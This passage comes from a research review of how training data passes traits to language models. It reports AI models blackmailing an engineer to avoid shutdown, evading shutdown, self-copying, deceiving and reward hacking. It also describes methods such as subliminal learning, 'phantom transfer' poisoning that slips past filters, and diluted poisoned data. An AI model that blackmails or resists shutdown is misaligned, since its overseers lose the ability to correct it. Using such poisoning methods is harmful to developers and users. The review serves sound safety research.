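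A derivation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher is the student plus a small change $\Delta_T$. (In their experiments, $\Delta_T$ is a vector added to the activations, but the same reasoning applies to a small change in the weights.) Training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities first moves it in the direction

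$$F\,\Delta_T,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top\Lambda J\big],$$

where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the change and $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the predicted token probabilities. $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which for a language model's usual loss is the same as the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It has no negative eigenvalues, so

$$\Delta_T^\top F\,\Delta_T\ge 0.$$

A small training step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the teacher belongs to another model family, because the teacher is then not a small change away from the student.

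Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. One group proposed that certain number tokens are coupled to animal names, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A second group still saw the effect after removing those tokens, and traced it to positions where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different next tokens.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured how the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, but when the student was trained on ordinary numbers, their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all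 of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait, but not all of it.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned the preferences whose vectors were better at steering the original model. In Qwen, four of the vectors had no effect on the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences transferred. Adding a vector presumably has some effects that a reader can interpret and others that are specific to the model. Filtering removes the interpretable effects, but the others remain in the numbers, and only a similar model can learn from them.

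The effect may be less common in practice than these experiments suggest. Blank and colleagues found it with LoRA but not when they fine-tuned all the weights of three models, and it also depended on the optimizer.

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples, but Chen and colleagues showed that a smaller set can contain enough information. A few hundred sequences were enough for the student to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly if it had the teacher's full probabilities for each token. With only the tokens the teacher sampled, the student recovered the vector much less accurately, even from tens of thousands of sequences.

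The difference comes from sampling noise. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the noise left after training on $N$ tokens has a variance of roughly $1/(\lambda N)$. Reaching the same precision therefore takes 100 times as many tokens in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 1. New responses to the old prompts reduced the noise as much as new prompts did. For this kind of trait, the teacher's prompts matter little, and its responses differ mostly by chance.

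Influence scores can still pick up signals that people can't read. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a model on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model. They estimated how each number would affect the model's favourite animal, then trained again while ignoring selected numbers. This changed which animal the model named. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds, so no general list of suspicious numbers could exist. The results are preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works.

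### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues got a trait to pass between model families by using ordinary instructions and responses instead of numbers. If the effect needed a shared starting model, it would matter little to a developer who distills from another company's model. They gave the teacher model hidden instructions to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while answering everyday requests briefly. They then filtered out responses that seemed to refer to the favoured subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

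The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject as its favourite after training on text from Gemma 3:

| Subject | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a judge that knew about the attack | Every response paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on responses from a teacher without the hidden instructions almost never named these subjects. Each figure comes from 50 questions, with a standard error of up to seven points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The judge was told the subject and how the team had made the data, but it flagged at most 6% of the responses.

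Paraphrasing lowered the rate for all four subjects in GPT-4.1, and more than halved it for three of them in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues describe these reductions as marginal, which understates the effect. Some of the signal must therefore lie in the exact wording, though enough survives paraphrasing to pass on the trait.

### Faint meaning or an unreadable signal

One explanation is that every response leans slightly towards the subject, in ways that any model trained on human writing can pick up. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, questions whether the filters caught everything, citing work by Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia that suggests they may have missed associations such as the link between London and rain. Draganov and colleagues also consider shared associations a possible mechanism. They found that open-ended requests, which give the teacher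 more freedom in its answers, passed on the trait better than narrow factual ones.

Their companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, makes the case that the trait is carried by something less readable than the text's meaning. Even knowing the subject, the team could not identify which part of the data carried the trait. They also generated responses with a steering vector, and some of these openly praised the subject. If meaning carried the trait, this data should have transferred it better than the filtered data did, but it transferred it less well. That comparison is hard to interpret because the vector came from a smaller model than either student, and steering may have changed the text in other ways.

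The team trained a classifier on labelled responses to identify which of the four subjects a response favoured, if any. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so single responses contain only a very weak trace of the subject.

A weak trace is enough to pass on a trait when there are many responses. Suppose each response leans towards the subject by 2% of a standard deviation. Nobody would notice this in a single response, and a filter that judges responses one at a time would barely detect it. But the average of 50,000 responses would lie about 4.5 standard errors from neutral, and training can respond to that average.

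Faint traces of meaning in the text seem the more likely explanation for transfer between model families, because unrelated models share little besides the language they learned. If so, a reader who compared thousands of responses with a neutral set could in principle find the pattern. The same comparison would probably reveal nothing in subliminal learning, because the signal there depends on one model's quirks.

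### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Researchers planted the traits in both of those experiments. Google DeepMind has studied traits that students inherit without anyone intending it, which it calls hereditary traits. Its paper *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviours seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team's June 2026 follow-up, on why filters fail, studied three hereditary traits. Two are the date confusion and blackmail described in the previous section. The third is negative emotion, which measures how intense the model's distress is, from 0 to 10, when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

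The team gave seven possible reasons why such traits survive when developers filter out the examples that show them. Its experiments ruled out some of these for date confusion and blackmail:

| Why the trait might survive | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Milder versions of the trait remain in the data | Still possible |
| The student learns it subliminally | Unlikely, because the teacher and student started from different weights |
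| The model learned in pretraining how Gemini behaves, and the data tells it that it is Gemini | Less likely, because the three traits respond differently to the same changes |
| The model infers a whole character from the remaining responses | Still possible |
| The prompts don't show how to act in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because new responses to the same prompts change the trait |
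| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever data follows | Unlikely, because responses from other models can remove it |

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that kept the prompts fixed and changed which model answered them. Besides Gemini's and Olmo's responses, they used those of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The student scored higher on date confusion and blackmail when its teacher did, but it tended to doubt the date less often than its teacher and blackmail more often.

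The student trained on Olmo's responses recognized the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to act on the opportunity when it recognized it. The reduction in blackmail therefore does not seem to come only from the student being less able to recognize the opportunity.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model had answered the prompts. The choice of teacher model therefore explains at most two of the three traits.

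Whether a reader notices a trait in the data also depends on what they are looking for. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained student models on the outputs of a model that sometimes rationalized its choices. The students could learn to rationalize breaking a rule even from dilemmas where both options were allowed. A reader looking for strained justifications might find many in that data, even though a filter for broken rules would find none.

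### Changing the teacher instead of dropping the prompts

The most important result of the Gemini experiments, described in the previous section, is that replacing Gemini's responses to the date prompts removed date confusion and replacing its responses to the roleplay prompts removed blackmail, but dropping the prompts removed neither.

Conmy largely reproduced the blackmail result with open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 4.7% of test runs before he trained it on responses from Google's Gemma 4, and in 25.8% afterwards. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts, about 4% of the data, left the rate at 26.2%. When he instead had a Qwen model answer those prompts, the rate fell to 8.7%. That is still well above the Qwen model's own 2%, so some of the trait came from Gemma's other responses.

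He found something similar with censorship. A Llama model trained on Qwen's responses to 20,000 general prompts began to deny documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government. A classifier flagged only four of the responses as related to such subjects, and a model trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate to about 5%, while using Qwen's answers to the same prompts raised it to 48%.

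Conmy also tested the idea that a student behaves like its teacher because it identifies as that teacher. He trained a Qwen base model on responses from Gemma 3, which readily expresses distress, and removed every response that mentioned Gemma or its maker. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed as much negative emotion as before. Stricter filtering for negative emotion removed about twice as many responses but only lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, which is within the variation between runs. These scores are low and mostly reflect mild expressions of frustration.

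Student models don't always inherit their teachers' traits. Blackmail did not transfer from Gemma 4 to a smaller Qwen base model. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models for financial reasoning on responses from a heavily censored DeepSeek model and found no added censorship. Their company, CTGT, released the resulting models, so it has an interest in this result. The narrow subject of the training data may also have made transfer less likely than in Conmy's experiment.

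### The source of a text as the unit of attribution

Most attribution methods predict what happens when a document counts for less. Changing the teacher keeps the prompt and replaces the response $z$ with another response $z'$. In a dataset of $N$ examples, the influence formula gives these predicted effects on a behaviour $f$:

$$\text{dropping: } -\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{N},\qquad \text{replacing: } \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z')-\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{N}.$$

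The two can differ greatly. If thousands of other Gemini responses have already trained the student to express doubt about the date, one more will change the student little, so its gradient and score will tend to be small. An Olmo response that accepts the date contradicts what the student has learned, so its gradient should be much larger. Ranking the existing data can't reveal this, because the Olmo response isn't in the data.

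Interpretability researchers faced a similar problem when studying which activations matter to a model's output. Their usual solution is to replace an activation with one from another prompt instead of setting it to zero. Google DeepMind compares changing the teacher to this method.

For traits like these, it may be more useful to identify which model wrote the responses than to look for documents that contain the trait. A developer who records which model wrote each response can test models instead of individual documents. This takes far fewer training runs, since a dataset might have a million documents but only 20 models that wrote them. The OLMo 2 result in the previous section is consistent with this approach, because harmful responses fell most when the experimenters dropped every pair that involved any of four particular models.

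Knowing which teacher wrote the text does not explain what in the writing had the effect, because changing the teacher changes the style, length and quality of the text as well as the trait. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini passes on a tendency to blackmail because it readily plays roles, which is visible in its responses. But Conmy points out that it wasn't obvious beforehand to look for roleplay.

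A source's effect can also depend on the rest of the data, so testing each source separately can miss it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could produce a hidden trait when mixed with clean examples. In one experiment with a small model, the rate of misaligned responses under a particular instruction rose from 7% to 16%, although only a fifth of the mixture was harmful.

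### Looking for a hidden trait with GhostBusters

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution methods can find a trait that readers miss. They knew which trait each dataset carried, and they had clean responses for comparison. Their method, GradDiff, is unsupervised: it identifies the trait without anyone specifying what to look for.

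Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, describes further results, which are less certain because they are secondhand. According to the summary, GradDiff gave the four datasets the labels British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. If that is right, it supports the case for faint meaning, because a person would recognize all four themes.

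Barlark also reports that replacing the altered responses with clean versions generally worked better than deleting them. When the team replaced only a small share, replacing the responses chosen by MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, weakened the trait much more than replacing those chosen by an LLM judge. A variant of MAGIC designed for replacement did better still, while random replacement had almost no effect. Replacing a larger share at random also helped, so some of the benefit came simply from adding clean data.

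According to Barlark, the team acknowledges that the methods were slow and expensive to run and that Phantom Transfer is an unrealistically favourable test. A developer investigating an unplanned trait would not already have a clean version of every response, and would first have to find a teacher that lacks the trait.

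## Adding and removing documents to test causes

A developer can test whether a kind of text, such as stories about hostile AIs, causes a trait without scoring any documents. The developer changes that text's share of the training data, trains the model and measures the trait. The experiments that changed the teacher used this method, with one model's responses as the class of text. Unlike attribution methods, which start from a behaviour and search for text that might explain it, this method can't find a source that nobody suspected, but its results come from real training runs instead of an approximation.

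Adding or removing a class of documents shows only the effect of the class as a whole. If adding a million stories makes a model more hostile, many of them may have had no effect, and some may have made it friendlier. When the stories are redundant, dividing the total change by a million does not give the effect of one story.

### The controls these experiments need

Adding documents lengthens training and removing them shortens it, so the models in a comparison should train on the same number of tokens, with neutral text filling the gap. Comparing with an untouched model isn't enough, as Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on model-written articles, research papers and forum threads about why people use AI assistants. In one collection most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. Each model then played a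 game in which it could send up to $10 to a stranger, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. Models trained on the exploitative collection sent less than models trained on the helpful one, but both sent more than the original Qwen. Comparing the exploitative-collection models only with the original would have suggested that text about exploitation makes a model more generous.

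The two collections came from the same 1,625 scenarios, and each document had a counterpart with the same task, genre and outline, so the users' motives were the main difference. The team also tested other features the exploitative documents shared. Models trained on the exploitative documents attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while models trained on emotional accounts of good and bad luck were less suspicious. A new version of the exploitative collection that avoided describing how assistants behave still produced the same beliefs about users. When exploitative documents made up 1% of the training tokens and web text made up the rest, models endorsed the documents' claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

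The models being compared also need the same later training, because a small difference there can outweigh the inserted documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional job assigning crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of allocation rules, another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control model on unrelated text. They then trained all three on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these rates to 13% and 46%.

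As in other retraining tests, each condition needs several runs. Kumar and colleagues trained three models per condition, but Baines and colleagues mostly trained one. Repeating runs is hardest when the experiment changes pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls controlled sweeps over the pretraining mix computationally prohibitive for large language models. It instead uses a small artificial testbed where the share of one type of data can vary from 32.5% to 100%.

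### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed language models' pretraining data to test whether text about misbehaving AIs leads a model to misbehave when acting as an AI. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. The models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000.

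The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

For each article question, language models then wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. These were news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The team added one set or the other to the unfiltered data, where it made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, which let them check whether the effect spread beyond the scenarios in the documents.

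The team trained another model on data without most of the text about AI. A blocklist flagged any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000". It also flagged documents that mentioned an intelligent machine or similar entity along with a negative word such as "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

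The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. "At the end" means the team added the documents during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Synthetic documents made up half of those tokens.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
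| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned-AI documents at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding documents about aligned AIs had the clearest effect before post-training, lowering the rate from 45% to 9%, and the drop extended to the textbook questions. The best-controlled comparison is between the two models that had synthetic documents throughout training, whose rates were 51% and 9%. Their documents covered the same scenarios in similar amounts of text and differed mainly in what the AI chose to do. The unfiltered model is a less exact control because its pretraining came from an earlier project and included no extra text in place of the synthetic documents.

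The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence. The team presented the two options in both orders, so a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%. The 51% may only mean that the model had no preference. The score also didn't rise on the textbook questions. The models that received the misaligned-AI documents at the end scored well above chance on both sets, which is better evidence that such text can make a model choose misaligned actions.

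Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, but the blocklist removed much more than stories about dangerous AIs. The team designed it to miss as little as possible, and it flagged many documents for technical terms such as "machine learning" and a podcast transcript for a remark about "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. The drop therefore can't be credited to removing negative portrayals alone. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position, which pulls a score towards 50% and could explain part of the gap. Combining the filter with the aligned-AI documents lowered the rate from 9% to 4%, but this advantage largely disappeared after post-training.

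### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. The model trained with aligned-AI documents throughout still gave misaligned answers 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. When the system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. Further fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code left the differences between models mostly unchanged.

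The misaligned-AI documents had opposite effects depending on when the models trained on them. After post-training, the model that trained on them throughout gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model, but the model that trained on them at the end gave more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They could not explain why the first model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misaligned-AI documents had not changed. Each condition had only one training run, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

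This post-training was a fairly mild test of whether the effects last. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the evaluation covered deception and power-seeking. It also included no reinforcement learning.

### What the questions can and cannot show

The questions have clear answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But the questions only measure which of two written options a model selects for an AI, not what the model would do over a long task with access to tools. Models of this size could not carry out such a task.

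The synthetic documents also closely resemble the test. A model could learn that AIs in such scenarios refuse to deceive their developers, and then choose the matching option, without becoming more honest in general. The textbook questions reduce this concern only partly, because the same model wrote them in the same format and on related risks. The team also tried two collections of fiction about benevolent AIs, mostly set in ordinary situations. These were much less effective than the scenario documents, possibly because the stories were less like the test or because many of their tokens were plot and scenery.

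A low score did not prevent emergent misalignment. All four main models, including the one trained on aligned-AI documents, became broadly misaligned after the team fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. No pretraining condition was consistently better than the others.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another trained on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On seven chat evaluations, including tests for deception and blackmail, the first two copies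 mostly scored about the same. On tests of the models as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The copies trained on either set of documents scored at least as well in chat as the copy that skipped the stage. OpenAI suggests that text about alignment may help by making the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaves. But the copy that skipped the stage was not trained on neutral text in place of the documents, so the extra training itself could have caused any improvement.

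A model's statements about a principle can also differ from its behaviour. After training on the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' charter model usually chose profit but still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring. Synthetic documents taught a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, and the model defended this belief even in debate, but it still became broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. In an insertion experiment that measured only the stated belief, the documents would have appeared to work.

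### From features of misalignment to web pages

Tice and colleagues began with a hypothesis about which text mattered, whereas Vetter and colleagues found their villain stories by starting from features inside models that had already become misaligned. Vetter's team took four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field. They then compared the copies' SAE features on 44 prompts and selected about 30 per model that might affect misalignment, such as features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's rules.

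To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team turned them up in the copies trained on good advice. About a fifth of the features made the models give misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from the 200 that had increased most almost never caused misaligned answers. In some of the misaligned copies, turning a single feature down cut the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

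The models' own pretraining data is not public, so the team searched one million pages from Olmo 3's data for text that activates these features. They ranked the pages by a feature's average activation over each page's tokens, which amounts to Kowal and colleagues' vector filter with an SAE feature as the vector. The top results included fan-site pages about villains, first-person accounts of abusive relationships, and stories of vigilantes. For the sarcasm features, the top results contained mockery on many topics.

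To see whether such pages could cause misalignment, the team took the top 50,000 for each of three features. Language models filtered them for quality and misaligned content and wrote a user question to go with each page. The team kept the 1,000 best pairs per feature and made two versions. In the first, a model removed web clutter from the human-written text but was told to preserve its content and tone. In the second, the model used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The team also made both versions from random pages. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the higher learning rate:

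| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text from top-ranked pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written text from random pages | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from top-ranked pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so the high rates of incoherence limit what the human-written text could show. Among coherent answers, about 7% were misaligned with the top-ranked pages and about 3% with the random pages. With the same settings in Gemma 2 and Llama, however, the random pages produced more misaligned answers than the top-ranked ones. These results do not consistently show that the human-written pages made models misaligned.

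The synthetic pairs had an effect, and it depended on their content. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher with pairs from top-ranked pages than with pairs from random pages. But each condition had only one training run, and only the Gemma 3 comparison in the table was statistically significant by itself. The comparison also can't show that the SAE features found the right pages. Only the top-ranked pages had passed through a filter that favoured misaligned content, which could account for some or all of the difference.

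### Why resemblance was not enough

A feature's activation, like a judge's rating, describes a page's content, not its effect on a model. An account of an abusive relationship may strongly activate a feature for coercive control. But if the victim is the narrator, training a model on that account may teach it to describe abuse from the victim's point of view without teaching it to manipulate anyone.

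When the team fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature, that feature became more active, as expected, in 21 of 23 cases. Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature at every token, and the team chose the strength that produced the most misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. Fine-tuning on web pages may change the feature too little to have the same effect as steering, and it also changes many other things.

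The format probably matters too. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to follow a user's question with an assistant's answer, and a web page is out of place there. Models trained on the raw pages often produced text that read like a web page. The synthetic pairs instead show an assistant giving a bad answer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such pairs may connect a character the model learned in pretraining to its role as an assistant, without teaching the character from scratch.

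Since a model wrote the synthetic pairs, their phrasing could also explain the difference. Human-written answers in the same format would help separate the two explanations, but the team did not test any. The dispatch experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that demonstrations matter. Two of the charter's rules appeared in midtraining but never in the later fine-tuning examples. After midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time, up from 19%. Gemma 3 27B improved less, reaching 37% from a starting rate of 26%. The gains were smaller in both models when the team replaced worked examples of the two rules with the same amount of descriptive text.

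### Why fine-tuning does not recreate pretraining

Even a perfect fine-tuning test would leave open whether the pages had mattered in pretraining. Suppose a document $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ at step $t$ of a training run that ends at step $T$. With plain gradient descent, the final parameters change by approximately

$$-\epsilon\,\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

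where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate and $H_s$ the Hessian of the training loss at step $s$. One fine-tuning step on $z$ changes the finished model by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_T).$$

The gradients differ because the model changed in between. Early in pretraining, a story about a villain may help the model form its first representation of villains. The finished model already has that representation, so the same story may teach it little beyond the story's wording and style.

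The factors in brackets describe how later training changes the document's effect. Some of that effect may fade, while the rest shapes how the model learns from later text. A short fine-tuning run has no later training. It also presents a thousand similar pages close together, while pretraining scatters them among billions of tokens on other subjects.

The reversal that Tice and colleagues found with misaligned-AI documents suggests this difference can matter in practice. But their late insertion used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so timing may not fully explain the reversal. The direct test for the villain pages would be to add or remove them during pretraining or midtraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

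## Telling pretraining and post-training contributions apart

An assistant that resorts to blackmail in a test could have acquired the tendency in several ways. Post-training may have created it. Pretraining may have taught the model how a threatened AI behaves, and post-training may then have evoked that behaviour by teaching the model to act as an AI. Or the pretrained model may already have tended to blackmail, and post-training failed to suppress the tendency. The finished model behaves the same way in each case, but its developer would need to change different data depending on which one occurred.

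A trait can also depend on more than one stage. Let $r(P,S)$ be the rate of blackmail after training on pretraining data $P$ and SFT data $S$, and suppose that replacing either dataset is enough to lower it:

$$r(P,S)=60\%,\qquad r(P',S)=r(P,S')=r(P',S')=10\%.$$

Replacing only the pretraining data or only the SFT data lowers the trait's rate by 50 points, and replacing both lowers it by the same amount. The two contributions don't add up to the total, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the trait came from each stage. A researcher who varied only one stage would find a large effect and might mistake that stage for the whole cause.

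### Testing checkpoints after each stage

The most direct approach is to run the same test on the checkpoint saved after each stage. This requires access to the base model (the model after pretraining), which companies with closed models don't provide. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, researchers who study only closed models can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models.

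Comparing only two checkpoints can hide opposing changes between them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on 76 prompts about evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. An LLM judge flagged 25% of responses after SFT, 38% after DPO, 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and 12% at the end. Someone who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints would conclude that later training halved the tendency and miss that DPO and early reinforcement learning had apparently raised it first. The 46% figure is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that checkpoint. The study also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which could remove the conclusions of a model that reasons at length.

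*Where Do LLM Values Come From* covers a sibling model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, using 43,960 queries that each involve choosing between two values. Safety-related values rose in the model's ranking during SFT and fell after DPO, but reinforcement learning changed little. In the Think model, reinforcement learning produced the largest change. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a researcher can't assume that a training stage has the same effect on two models from one family. Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in Tülu 3 either. Quirks learned during SFT grew stronger or weaker in later stages but generally did not disappear.

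A small change at one stage may reflect that stage's data rather than the limits of the training method. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on subjects such as immigration. SFT changed these positions early and often by a lot. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of model-written tasks, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Preference training on standard data had little effect afterwards, because the preferred and rejected responses mostly took similar positions. It could also change the model's positions when the pairs were built to express clearly different values.

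### Getting an earlier model to answer as an assistant

A base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions, so a low score may only mean that it wasn't acting as an assistant. Researchers therefore prompt it with a format to follow. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question. Rosser and Lee started the midtrained Olmo model's reasoning with "Okay," which brought out several of the finished assistant's habits. If a trait appears after such a neutral opening, later training probably brought it out rather than created it.

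Longer openings are harder to interpret. If researchers supply the first half of a flattering reply, a good text predictor will continue the flattery, even if it would not have flattered on its own.

Finding a representation of the trait inside an early model is even weaker evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports usable vectors for evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. A model needs such a representation to predict what a villain will say next, so having one doesn't mean the model tends to act like a villain. In the same study, the two vectors became less effective at steering the model mainly during DPO. Steering measures how far researchers can push a model, which can differ from what the model does unprompted. In both behavioural studies of Olmo 3 described above, scores moved in the less safe direction after DPO.

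### Swapping base models and post-training data

Researchers can separate the stages more cleanly by applying the same post-training to different base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using a method they call "cross-tuning". They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence an estimate.

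The resulting models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. On a measure of how well a grouping separates the models, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the groups that shared a base model overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining data alone. The team saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

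Pretraining can also influence a trait through the reward model, which scores responses during some kinds of reinforcement learning and is usually built from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama-based models favoured "agency" and the Gemma-based models favoured "communion", a difference they traced to the pretrained models. A trait that first appears during reinforcement learning could therefore come from the reward model's pretraining.

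The reverse experiment keeps the earlier training stages fixed and changes the later ones. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that had acquired compassion for animals during midtraining. Later training on helpfulness weakened this value, but training on code preserved it. A trait missing from a finished model may therefore have been present earlier, and another developer's post-training might have kept it.

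### Three explanations for blackmail by Claude 4

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Claude 4 did this:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
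2. The behaviour had generalized from other parts of training, such as training on capabilities.
3. Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the AI in the scenario acts on its own and uses tools. They think Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do, and that it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

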